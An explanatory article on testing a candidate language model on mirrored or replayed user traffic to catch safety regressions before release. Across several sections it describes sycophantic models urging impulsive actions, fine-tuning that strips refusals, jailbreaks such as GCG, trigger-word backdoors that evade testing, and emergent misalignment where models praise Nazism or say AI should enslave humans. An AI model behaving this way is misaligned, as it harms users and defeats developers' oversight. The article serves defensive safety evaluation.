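# Detecting safety regressions in a new model version before release, using mirrored traffic

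## What does it mean to test a new model version on copied traffic?

Shadow testing means trying out a new version of software on real requests before anyone depends on it. The operator copies the requests that users send to the current version, sends the copies to the new one, and stores its answers without showing them to users. The practice comes from ordinary web services, but developers of language models also use it to learn, before release, whether a new version of a chatbot will behave worse than the current one.

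The current model is the version that users talk to now. The candidate model is the version under test, and it is also called the shadow model while its replies stay hidden from users. Mirrored traffic consists of copies of real user requests, which can be sent to the candidate immediately or later. A shadow run is one complete test on this traffic. Here, it is meant to catch safety regressions, where one version gives more harmful replies, refuses more requests needlessly or resists attacks less well than the version before it.

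### What changes between two versions

Most model updates involve more training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem on a bad update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, describes the process. Engineers start with a base model and do supervised fine-tuning, which trains it on a broad set of ideal replies written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes replies like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights affect how the resulting model behaves.

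The balance between those weights is easy to upset. In April 2025 OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and data freshness. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The model began to validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. The rollout finished on a Friday. On Sunday night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation, to reduce the effect. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

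Developers also update system prompts, which requires no training but can still do damage. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to its coding assistant's system prompt that capped final replies at 100 words and the text between tool calls at 25. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. After users complained, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, and two models scored 3% lower on one of them. It withdrew the line four days after shipping it. The change reduced coding quality, not safety, but a single sentence of instructions could also change what a model refuses without internal testing detecting it.

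Developers can also change only the filter, a separate system that reads each exchange with the model and blocks it if it looks dangerous. The likely regression is then needless refusal. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a filter that raised the refusal rate on 5,000 randomly sampled conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that even this small increase, along with the computing it required, limited the filter's practical use. It also describes a successor that was run in shadow on production traffic and flagged 0.05% of it.

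The test should cover the whole configuration, since training, prompt and filter all shape what reaches the user. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) similarly argues that undoing a release should mean rolling back the model together with everything it depends on.

### Three kinds of regression

An innocent question can get a harmful reply. For example, a user might write that she forgot yesterday's tablet and ask whether to take two today. The current model's answer is to check the leaflet or ring a pharmacist, while the candidate's is to take both. The question gave neither version a reason to refuse, so the regression is entirely in the content of the answer.

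The candidate can make two kinds of error when deciding whether to refuse a request. Over-refusal is declining a request that it should have answered, such as a question about how to kill a frozen process on a Linux computer, which it declines because the question contains the word "kill". Harmful compliance is answering a request that it should have declined.

The candidate may also be more susceptible than the current model to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give an answer it was trained to withhold. For example, both versions might refuse to write a cruel limerick about a named classmate. If the user then asks for a scene from a school play in which a character recites that limerick, and only the candidate complies, the candidate has become easier to jailbreak. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the answer sought.

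A developer has to track all three together, because a candidate that refused every request would produce no harmful replies and resist every jailbreak but would be useless.

### Live mirroring and replay

Cloud providers offer live mirroring as a standard feature. AWS's *Shadow tests* describes how Amazon's SageMaker service copies incoming requests to the new variant in real time, returns only the production variant's responses to the calling application, and lets the customer discard the shadow responses or log them for comparison. Microsoft's *Perform safe rollout of new deployments for real-time inference* describes the equivalent in Azure, which limits mirroring to 50% of live traffic to protect the service's bandwidth quota. Both companies present the feature mainly as a check for operational faults, such as slow responses and server errors, and leave customers to evaluate the content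 of the responses.

For conventional software, comparing the old and new versions can be fairly mechanical. Microsoft's *Shadow Testing*, part of an engineering playbook, recommends tools such as Diffy, which came out of Twitter. Diffy sends each request to both versions and compares the responses, on the premise that two implementations are equivalent if they give similar responses to a large and varied enough set of requests. This premise fails for a chatbot because one model can word its answer to the same question differently each time. A text comparison would report differences nearly everywhere, and almost none of them would matter, so a person or an automated judge has to assess each reply.

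Instead of mirroring live traffic, the developer can replay stored conversations later. The developer cuts off a logged conversation after one of the user's messages and has the candidate model write the next reply. The conversation up to and including that message is called the prefix, and generating a new reply to it is called resampling. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, tests a replay method of this kind, OpenAI's Deployment Simulation.

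*Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends live mirroring because live requests arrive with batch sizes and prompt lengths that a fixed offline batch does not reproduce. Replay loses those conditions, but it lets the developer test a second candidate, or a repaired version of the first, on the same prefixes at whatever pace the available computers allow. This looks like a good trade for safety testing, because the content of a reply matters more than its speed. Replay is less suitable when the reply depends on something that has changed since the original request, such as the results of a web search.

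Copied traffic can also have side effects. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on how to release changes to large online services, calls the technique "traffic teeing" and warns that the copies can distort the comparison. If both versions share a cache, for example, each can reuse data the other has just loaded, so the measurements overstate performance. The risks are greater with a chatbot that can take actions. A candidate with access to a user's real mailbox might resend an email that the current version has already sent.

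### How a shadow run differs from the other tests

Developers also try out a new version on fixed test sets, in canary releases and in A/B tests. These methods differ from a shadow run in whose prompts the candidate receives or in who sees its reply.

| Test | Whose prompts | Who sees the candidate's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set | Prompts that the evaluators wrote or picked in advance | The evaluators |
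| Shadow run | Copies of real users' messages | No user; automated scorers read it |
| Canary release | A small share of live user requests | The users who sent them |
| A/B test | Live requests from one of two user groups | The users in that group |

The prompts in a fixed test set are picked, although some sets do contain real messages. The set that Williams and colleagues used as a baseline consists of production prompts that had already made earlier models misbehave. Such a set is good for stress-testing, and every version faces the same questions. But it is a poor guide to how often problems arise in ordinary use, because the selection leaves out ordinary traffic.

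A canary release gives the new version to a small part of the live service for a limited time and compares it with the rest. In an example from Google, the new version fails on 20% of requests and the canary takes 5% of traffic, so 1% of all requests fail instead of 20%. This works very well when the failure is a web page that does not load, but when it is dangerous medical advice, users have still read that advice in 1% of requests. In a shadow run, users never see the new version's answers, which is the main reason to do it first. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* places shadow traffic after an offline check on fixed prompts and before the canary.

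The line between canary releases and A/B tests is less clear. Google considers canarying effectively a form of A/B testing. The article *Canary Release*, on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, separates them because a canary should expose a fault within minutes or hours, whereas an A/B test can need days to reach statistical significance. Teams also tend to use canaries to find faults, and A/B tests to learn how users behave with the new version and whether they prefer it.

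A shadow run cannot supply that preference. No user sees the candidate's reply, so no one rates it, complains, rephrases the question or acts on the advice. The conversation also cannot develop from that reply. In live mirroring, the user's next message responds to what the current model wrote, so the candidate must continue a conversation whose earlier answers came from another model. In replay, the test normally stops after one reply. Williams and colleagues call their method a single-turn approximation that may miss how user and model adapt to each other, though in preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. This limitation should matter most for harms that build up over a long exchange, such as a model that agrees a little more each time the user pushes.

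The user's reaction can also miss safety problems, so it should not be treated as the better evidence. Before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI ran an A/B test, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The offline evaluations generally looked good too. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. None of its release tests tracked sycophancy. Because a shadow run uses real people's messages, it would probably have logged plenty of flattering replies, but nobody would have noticed them without scoring for flattery.

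### Scoring the replies, and the errors that scorers make

A large shadow run produces far more replies than people can read, so developers score them with a safety scanner, which is any automated system that labels a reply as harmful or harmless. One common type, the safety classifier, is a model trained to output a harm label or score for a text. The other, the model grader, is a general language model that receives a written policy and judges whether a reply breaks it. Some developers may also use a reward model, which has learned from people's preferences to score how good a reply is and normally provides a training signal.

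All of them make mistakes, and a few standard measures describe how many. The table below shows a made-up run of 100,000 replies, 100 of which are truly harmful.

| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner flags the reply | 90 | 999 |
| Scanner passes the reply | 10 | 98,901 |

Prevalence is the share of all replies that are harmful, here 100 per 100,000. Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of harmful replies that the scanner flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless replies that it flags, here 999 out of 99,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are harmful, here 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%.

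The scanner's precision is low because harmful replies are rare, even though it has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate. If 10,000 of the 100,000 replies were harmful, the same scanner would flag 9,000 of them along with 900 harmless ones, and its precision would be 91%.

The rarity of harmful replies also makes versions harder to compare. Suppose the current model produces the replies in the table and the candidate produces twice as many harmful ones, 200 per 100,000. The scanner would flag 1,178 of the candidate's replies and 1,089 of the current model's, an increase of only 8% even though the number of harmful replies doubled.

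Published figures need to be read with the same care. The 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues report is a flag rate, the share of all traffic that their filter would have stopped, rightly or wrongly. Because nearly all traffic is harmless, the false-positive rate was at most about 0.05%. The flag rate doesn't measure sensitivity, since a filter that missed every real attack could have the same rate. To find out what their filter would miss, they had people attack it for more than 1,700 hours in total.

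## Why can fine-tuning make a model less safe when nobody intends it?

Fine-tuning is further training of a working model, usually on a fairly small set of example questions and answers. A developer might use it to teach the model medical vocabulary or a house style. Sometimes the new version also answers dangerous requests that the old one declined, even though the examples had nothing to do with danger. Researchers disagree about the size and cause of this effect. The cause matters for a shadow run because some causes would make the candidate answer plain harmful requests, while others would barely change its behaviour on ordinary traffic.

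### The 2023 experiments

The early evidence comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), in which Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. Some training sets contained up to 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. Another contained ten conversations that taught the model to call itself absolutely obedient but included no harmful content. The rest were ordinary data, including Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers.

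The researchers then gave each model 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 graded every reply from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of replies that received a 5.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 "obedience" examples, 10 passes | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
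| Alpaca, 1 pass | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, 1 pass | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. An accidental regression would look like the bottom two rows, where the damage is much smaller but still large enough to worry a developer. The damage was also uneven across categories, with safety consistently weaker on malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning.

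These percentages are shares of harmful requests, and they would be much smaller as shares of all traffic in a shadow run. Suppose the model should decline one user request in 1,000. Llama-2's rise from 0.3% to 16.1% after fine-tuning on Alpaca would then add about 16 harmful replies per 100,000 requests. The scanner in the earlier hypothetical run would raise far more false alarms than that.

### What later studies found

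Later results are less uniform. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on the Alpaca and Dolly datasets and tested them with SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests. Harmful compliance rose substantially in every case, but the size of the rise depended partly on the random seed used in training. In the most extreme case, five models that differed only in their seed fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests. Scores also varied when the researchers repeated the test on a single unchanged model.

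A year later, some of the same researchers got mixed results. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on harmless datasets and tested them on 1,840 unsafe prompts. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged 5.1% of the original Llama-3.1-8B's replies. That share rose to 6.9% after the model was trained on school mathematics and fell to 3.6% after it was trained on science questions. For Qwen-3-4B, the share fell from 27.0% to 8.5% after the mathematics training. The direction of change could also depend on the prompts. The Llama model trained on mathematics looked safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set drawn from another benchmark, BeaverTails.

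One apparent regression came mostly from the format of the replies. After Qwen-3-4B was trained on multiple-choice questions, the flagged share of its replies jumped to 48.7%. The researchers read the outputs and found that the model had begun answering unsafe prompts with single letters, and that Llama Guard had labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. A shadow run can produce the same kind of false alarm, so someone should read a sample of the flagged replies before concluding that the candidate has become dangerous.

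In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found hardly any safety damage from fine-tuning on Alpaca. On one standard set of harmful requests, three Llama 3 and Qwen3 models scored between 1.00 and 1.13 after training, on a scale where 1 is a clear refusal and 5 is explicit harmful help. Their training sets generally had 1,000 examples, while Fraser and colleagues used 14,624, which may explain part of the difference in results.

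It is unclear how far these findings apply to a large developer's own updates. Most of the later experiments train small open models with no safety data, whereas OpenAI includes safety among the rewards in its reinforcement learning. That should limit how much a model loses its tendency to refuse harmful requests, but it did not prevent the flattery in the GPT-4o update.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

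A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. So a reply that starts with "I cannot" tends to continue as a refusal, even if the model has had no safety training. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, using the base version of Llama-2-7B, which had learned only to predict text. The model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. When the researchers forced its replies to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%.

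Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by changing only the opening, and it seems to do so. The researchers compared safety-trained models with their raw versions at each token of harmful answers, using KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The two versions differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less afterwards.

This makes the refusals easy to undo. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which for each token in an example answer is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that token. If a safe model gives the opening "Sure" a probability of 0.001 after a harmful request, the loss for that token is 6.9. A later token with a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.7. The largest losses tend to produce the largest corrections, so training changes the opening most. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a model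 on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates to the weights.

They think the same weakness helps explain the damage from fine-tuning on harmless data. This data should put less pressure on the model to change how its replies begin, since a safe model already begins its replies to harmless questions with an answer.

Later work qualifies this account. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that a model's internal state still distinguishes harmful from harmless text well into a reply, even past the point where refusals stop. Different training can also make refusals extend deeper into a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that safety training in stages suppresses unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 by 2.7 times as much as a standard method does.

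If fine-tuning changes the openings of responses a lot, the candidate will answer plain harmful requests, and a shadow run should show harmful compliance rising wherever users make such requests. A smaller change is harder to detect, because the candidate might still open with a refusal nearly every time and comply only when a jailbreak steers its first words. Resampling the same prefix many times would help a little, because it will occasionally produce an unlikely opening.

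### Refusal as a direction inside the model

As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces activations, long lists of numbers that can be treated as points in a space. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged these points over 128 harmful prompts, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted:

*r* = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

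They calculated this difference at many places in the model and kept the one that controlled refusal best. In all 13 open chat models they tested, adding *r* to the activations made the model refuse harmless requests, and erasing that direction made it stop refusing harmful ones. With *r* added, Google's Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

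If refusal on so many subjects depends on one direction, then training on a single subject could weaken refusal on all of them. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracked this direction in three models during ordinary instruction training and found that it drifted in all three, mostly early in training. The paper only conjectures that this drift makes models less safe.

The single refusal direction is probably a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, such as declining on policy grounds and declining because a task is beyond the model. Steering a model along any of them still produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and over-refusing harmless ones. According to the review in *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues (2025) also found a direction for harmfulness that is separate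 from the one for refusal, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

In a shadow run, a shift along a shared direction should change two measures at once. The model would comply with more harmful requests across many subjects and refuse fewer harmless questions, or the reverse. A developer who saw only the drop in refusals of harmless questions might take it for an improvement.

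Fine-tuning may also leave a model with a weakness that appears only under attack. *RefusalGuard* (2026) suggests that it may push harmful prompts towards the edge of the region of activations that triggers refusal. The model would still refuse plain requests, but a small disturbance could move them outside that region. A result in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) is consistent with this. A medical fine-tune of Llama-2-7b-chat had an attack success rate of 0% on plain harmful prompts and 31% under GCG, an automated search for text that defeats refusals. Adding back the original model's refusal direction cut the 31% to 4%. But the medical training may not have created the weakness, since Arditi and colleagues report a GCG success rate of 34.5% for the ordinary Llama-2 7B chat model, on a different set of prompts. Identifying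 a regression therefore requires testing both the current model and the candidate with the same attack.

### Forgetting

The oldest explanation is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an earlier skill while it learns a new one. All of a model's skills share the same weights, which fine-tuning adjusts to reduce the loss on the new examples. If none of those examples contains a harmful request, the loss doesn't penalise the model for losing its old refusals. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) describes a related idea called elasticity, in which further tuning lets the model return towards its behaviour before safety training, because safety training uses far less data than the original training on raw text.

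Fraser and colleagues tested whether the loss of safety came from the new content or from retraining itself. They kept the questions in Alpaca and Dolly, replaced the answers with ones the Llama model had written, and trained the model on the result. It complied with harmful requests much less often than after training on the original answers. With Dolly, it became slightly safer after one pass through the data, then got slightly worse. So retraining does little damage when the model has nothing new to learn. This fits the forgetting explanation but doesn't rule out the other mechanisms, because training a model on its own answers should also do little to change its opening words or its refusal direction.

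If simple forgetting is the cause, more training should also do more harm, but the evidence on this conflicts. In experiments by Fraser and colleagues, compliance with harmful requests rose or stayed high with further passes over the training data. Vishnubhotla and colleagues usually saw safety fall in the first two passes and then recover, for reasons they could not identify.

If a model has forgotten some of its safety training, a shadow run should show it complying with more harmful requests, even without clever prompts. The increase may be uneven across subjects, as the weaknesses were in the 2023 experiments. A developer should therefore break the results down by subject, because an average dominated by cooking and homework requests can hide a large drop in safety on fraud.

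### Narrow training that spreads

The mechanisms described so far make a model answer requests it should decline, whereas emergent misalignment makes it misbehave on innocent requests. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to praise Nazi ideology, give illegal advice and claim that AI should enslave humans when asked questions unrelated to code. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a small set of selected questions, compared with 0% for the original model. The figure for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

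In control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching. The researchers therefore suspect that the model picks up the apparent intent behind the answers. One hypothesis is that a single internal feature drives many kinds of bad behaviour, so training that strengthens it for code strengthens it for other tasks too. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which Betley and colleagues cite in support, identified a "toxic persona" feature of this kind.

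Developers are unlikely to knowingly train a commercial model on insecure code, so reward hacking is a more plausible cause of unintended misalignment. During reinforcement learning, a model can find a loophole that earns a high score without doing the task properly, and training then reinforces the trick. Betley and colleagues point to experiments by Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) in which models that learned such tricks on harmless tasks became misaligned more broadly. Filtering the training data may not be enough to prevent misalignment. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed any with sinister associations, but training another model on the rest could still pass on the misalignment.

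In principle, a shadow run is well suited to detecting emergent misalignment, because the misalignment appears in answers to innocent questions, which make up most of the traffic. A test that only counted refusals would miss it, since the models trained on insecure code typically still refused explicitly harmful requests. But the 20% figure is a poor guide to how often it would appear in real use, because the test questions included what the model would do as ruler of the world, which few users ask. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also describes the effect as broad but uneven across questions.

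The loss of safety may also appear only in particular contexts. Betley and colleagues found that models gave more misaligned answers when asked to reply in a code format like that of their training data, and some models showed the problem only then. Mirrored traffic from programmers might expose such a fault, but traffic from a general chat service might contain too few cases. Betley and colleagues also trained models that misbehaved only when a particular word appeared in the prompt. Qi and colleagues built a similar trigger into GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. The model's harmfulness rate was 4.2% on plain requests and 63.3% when the request ended with three chosen words. Real users would almost never type those words, so the model would pass a shadow run.

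Betley and colleagues acknowledge that most of the datasets behind these findings are at least partly synthetic. In one experiment that used incorrect answers written by people, the misalignment appeared together with incoherence, so it remains unclear how often ordinary flawed data would have this effect.

### When safety training goes too far

Training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Safety examples pair dangerous requests with refusals, and the model may learn to react to words common in those requests. Wang and colleagues put an alarming keyword in front of each of 300 harmless instructions, and Llama-3.1-8B refused all of them. When they put one keyword at a random position inside each instruction instead, the model refused 33%.

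Fine-tuning can increase over-refusal even when the update is not aimed at safety. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) compared public fine-tunes, made for purposes such as coding, with the models they started from. Every Qwen fine-tune did worse on over-refusal, by 20.1 percentage points on average, while the Llama fine-tunes improved by about 2.6 points. The direction of the change seems to depend on the model family as much as on the training.

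Training a model to answer harmless requests that it wrongly refused can also make it comply with harmful ones. Wang and colleagues built training sets of harmless requests that the model tended to refuse, each paired with an ordinary helpful answer. Llama Guard flagged none of the examples. After training, harmful compliance rose in all three models, with scores of 2.08 to 2.82 on the test where training on plain Alpaca had left them near 1. Compliance spread to harmful requests only when the training required a large change and the model could not fit the examples with a simple rule, such as ignoring a word in a fixed position. In two runs with the same keywords and answers, the attack success rate was 5% when such a rule was available and 69% when it was not.

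An ordinary fix for over-refusal should do less damage, since these researchers deliberately searched for wording that provoked refusals. But even the damage they caused barely affected ordinary requests. The retrained Llama-3.1-8B refused 3.5% of 200 ordinary instructions, compared with 3.0% before retraining. A shadow run that tracked refusals across everyday traffic would therefore have missed the change, which only harmful requests would have revealed.

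### Reducing the damage during training

The simplest precaution is to mix refusals of harmful requests into the new data. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset in 2023, its harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. With 250 safety examples added, the rate after training was 21.8%. Adding more examples made little further difference, with rates of 19.7% for 500 and 22.1% for 1,000, still about four times the original. Refusal examples can also teach a model to refuse harmless requests, so a developer who adds them needs to measure both harmfulness and over-refusal.

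Mixing seems to work better against emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues report that the experiments in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* produced the effect only when at least 75% of the training set was insecure code, and that a short later round of harmless training notably reduced it. The recovery may be incomplete. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) gives an example from a model that reads images. Later harmless training cut the misalignment score of one reply from 95 to 55, but the answer was still judgmental and stereotyped.

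Other methods protect the mechanism directly. In their work on the first few tokens, Qi and colleagues limited how much fine-tuning could change the probabilities of a reply's opening tokens. They also trained models on replies that start out harmful and then turn into refusals, which made several common attacks less effective.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, a method that compares the weights of a safety-trained model with those of its raw version to estimate which changes carry safety. It then adjusts any fine-tuning update that strays too far from those changes. With Llama-3.2-1B trained on science questions, SafeLoRA's safest setting cut the flagged share of replies from 10.8% to 6.0%, but accuracy on the science questions fell from 55.4% to 46.3%. With Qwen-3-8B on the same data, that setting lowered accuracy by about ten points and raised the flagged share from 5.7% to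 6.6%. A repaired candidate therefore needs its own shadow run, on the same prefixes as the version it replaces.

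## How is a shadow run set up, from sampled conversation to paired replies?

A replayed shadow run turns stored conversations into pairs of replies, with the current model and the candidate answering the same user message in each pair. The developer chooses the conversations, removes identifying details, cuts each conversation off after a user message, has both models answer that message, and scores the answers. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation is the most fully documented example.

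### Choosing the conversations

The developer first chooses which conversations to include. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all with the "Thinking" models of the GPT-5 series, which reason before they answer. They left out several kinds, including those with file attachments, which their software could not yet process.

| Traffic left out | What may go unmeasured |
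|---|---|
| Users who opted out of model improvement | Sensitive questions, if the people who ask them opt out more often |
| Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT keeps out of the user's history | Questions that people did not want on record |
| OpenAI employees | Harm from the company's own use of the model |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Work inside companies |
| API, through which other companies build on the model | Apps with their own system prompts and filters |
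| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Harmful actions, such as deleting files |
| Conversations with files | Instructions hidden in documents, or misread images |

The API gap is probably the most serious for safety. A company that builds a companion app on the model writes its own system prompt, and a candidate that behaves well under ChatGPT's prompt may behave badly under the app's. The model's developer could do a separate shadow run for each product but would need permission to use the data. According to *Data controls in ChatGPT*, OpenAI does not train on API or business traffic by default. On personal accounts, sharing is on unless the user turns it off.

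According to the same page, OpenAI may still train on a whole conversation if a user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down. A shadow run should not use these conversations to fill the gap left by opt-outs, because the replies people rate are unlikely to be typical.

Williams and colleagues sampled user messages uniformly from the eligible traffic, which gives long conversations more weight. Suppose the logs hold 1,000 conversations with one user message each and 100 conversations with 40 each. The long ones make up 9% of the conversations but contain 80% of the messages, so they should supply about 80% of the prefixes. This weighting is correct if the developer wants to know how many of the model's replies are harmful. Picking conversations at random and then one message from each would give too little weight to faults that appear late in a long exchange.

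The developer also has to choose the period from which to sample conversations. A long period covers more subjects and evens out seasonal changes, while a recent one is closer to what users will ask next. Williams and colleagues used long periods but later suspected that recent traffic would have been better, because misbehaviour rates often varied more while a single model was in service than between versions. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of that variation.

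### Privacy

Before any testing, the developer removes account identifiers and personal details from the text. OpenAI has published a small model for finding personal details, called Privacy Filter. It labels passages in eight categories, including names, addresses, phone numbers, account numbers and passwords, so that software can replace them with placeholders. On a standard benchmark, it found about 98% of the personal details. If it missed the other 2% at random, it would miss at least one detail in about 18% of conversations that contained ten details. OpenAI uses a version of the filter in its own privacy work but warns that it is "not an anonymization tool".

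The privacy objection to shadow runs is that people wrote these messages to get an answer, not to help test a later product, and that removing names does not make the messages anonymous. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) provides good evidence for the second point. Wen and Li matched 43 of 1,250 interviews that Anthropic had anonymised to particular people or their published work. They also built 822 artificial interviews around real people and had AI agents with web search try to identify those people. After they masked named entities, such as organisations and places, in a sample of the interviews where agents had succeeded, at least one agent still identified the person in 85.3% of the sample.

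That figure is too high for ordinary users, because the researchers chose people who had described themselves publicly on Reddit and linked to their own web pages. But a user who mentions an unusual job, a small town and a rare illness could be just as easy to find.

The usual reply is that a shadow run exposes very little. The developer already holds the conversations, no one is trying to identify the users, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports only aggregate findings. Users can also opt out.

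A dispute over ChatGPT logs shows that it matters who receives them. In a copyright case brought by the New York Times and other news organisations, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* reports that the plaintiffs wanted to analyse, among other things, how often ChatGPT attributed false statements to them. OpenAI (2025) objected that the order invaded the privacy of millions of users uninvolved in the case. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). According to the National Law Review, the magistrate judge had relied on three safeguards: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order limiting how the parties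 could use the logs.

A shadow run inside the company exposes users less than that order did, so the reply largely answers the worry about exposure. The reply is weaker on consent, since a setting that is on by default is weak evidence that users have agreed to it. The remaining risk is greatest when staff read flagged model replies, because those are likely to come from the most sensitive conversations. The developer can limit who reads them and delete the copies after the comparison.

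Stronger masking would protect users better but make the test less realistic. When Wen and Li replaced identifying facts with plausible false ones, the agents' average accuracy fell by half. In a shadow run, a false age could turn a safe answer about a medicine into a dangerous one. Even a simple placeholder can cause trouble, such as when a user asks how many days remain until an exam whose date has been masked. Both models receive the same altered text, so comparing them is still fairly sound, but their harm rates may not match those in real use.

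### Generating and scoring the replies

Suppose a user asked ChatGPT three questions about a tenancy agreement, and the developer sampled the second. The prefix contains the first question, the current model's answer to it, and the second question. The candidate then writes its own answer to the second question.

The candidate should run under the same conditions as it will after release, with the production system prompt, tools and sampling settings. Small details can matter, such as a date in the system prompt. The developer has to decide whether to give the original date or today's. The original date suits a question about "next Friday", but it will clash with live web search results.

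The scanner reads the whole prefix for context but labels only the last reply. Otherwise it could attribute to the candidate something harmful that the current model wrote earlier in the conversation. Williams and colleagues first ran an automated search of the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour they were not yet tracking. They then finalized the grading instructions for every category before measuring any rates, because a developer who adjusted the instructions after seeing the results could unintentionally hide a regression.

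If the product has an output filter, the developer should score each reply both before and after filtering. Suppose the current model writes 35 harmful replies per 100,000 and the candidate writes 55, but the filter lets only five through from each. Scores taken only after filtering would miss the increase. Users would see the additional harmful replies if the filter failed or if another product offered the model without it.

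Scores taken only before the filter, by contrast, overstate the harm that reaches users and don't show when the filter blocks harmless replies. The filter may also work less well on the candidate than on the current model, because a new version can phrase the same dangerous advice in a new way that the filter misses. Comparing scores from before and after the filter would show this.

### Conversations that another model began

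In both replays and live mirroring, the current model wrote the earlier answers in any prefix longer than one message. Williams and colleagues write "5.4→5.2" for a run in which GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from when GPT-5.2 was in service.

Using the current model's earlier replies as context for the candidate can hide a difference between the versions. If the current model has already refused a request twice, the candidate reads both refusals and may also refuse to stay consistent. It might have complied the first time if the user had been talking to it instead. Conversely, if the current model has already given half of a harmful answer, the candidate may continue it even if it would have refused the original request. A simple check is to look at replies to first messages separately, because no earlier answer can influence them.

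A user who writes "shorter, please" is reacting to a long answer from the current model, but the candidate might have given a short one. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues could measure the effect of using prefixes from another model's conversations by comparing the 5.4→5.2 run with a 5.4→5.4 run, in which the same model answered prefixes from its own conversations. This effect accounted for less of their largest forecast errors than faults in the test environment did.

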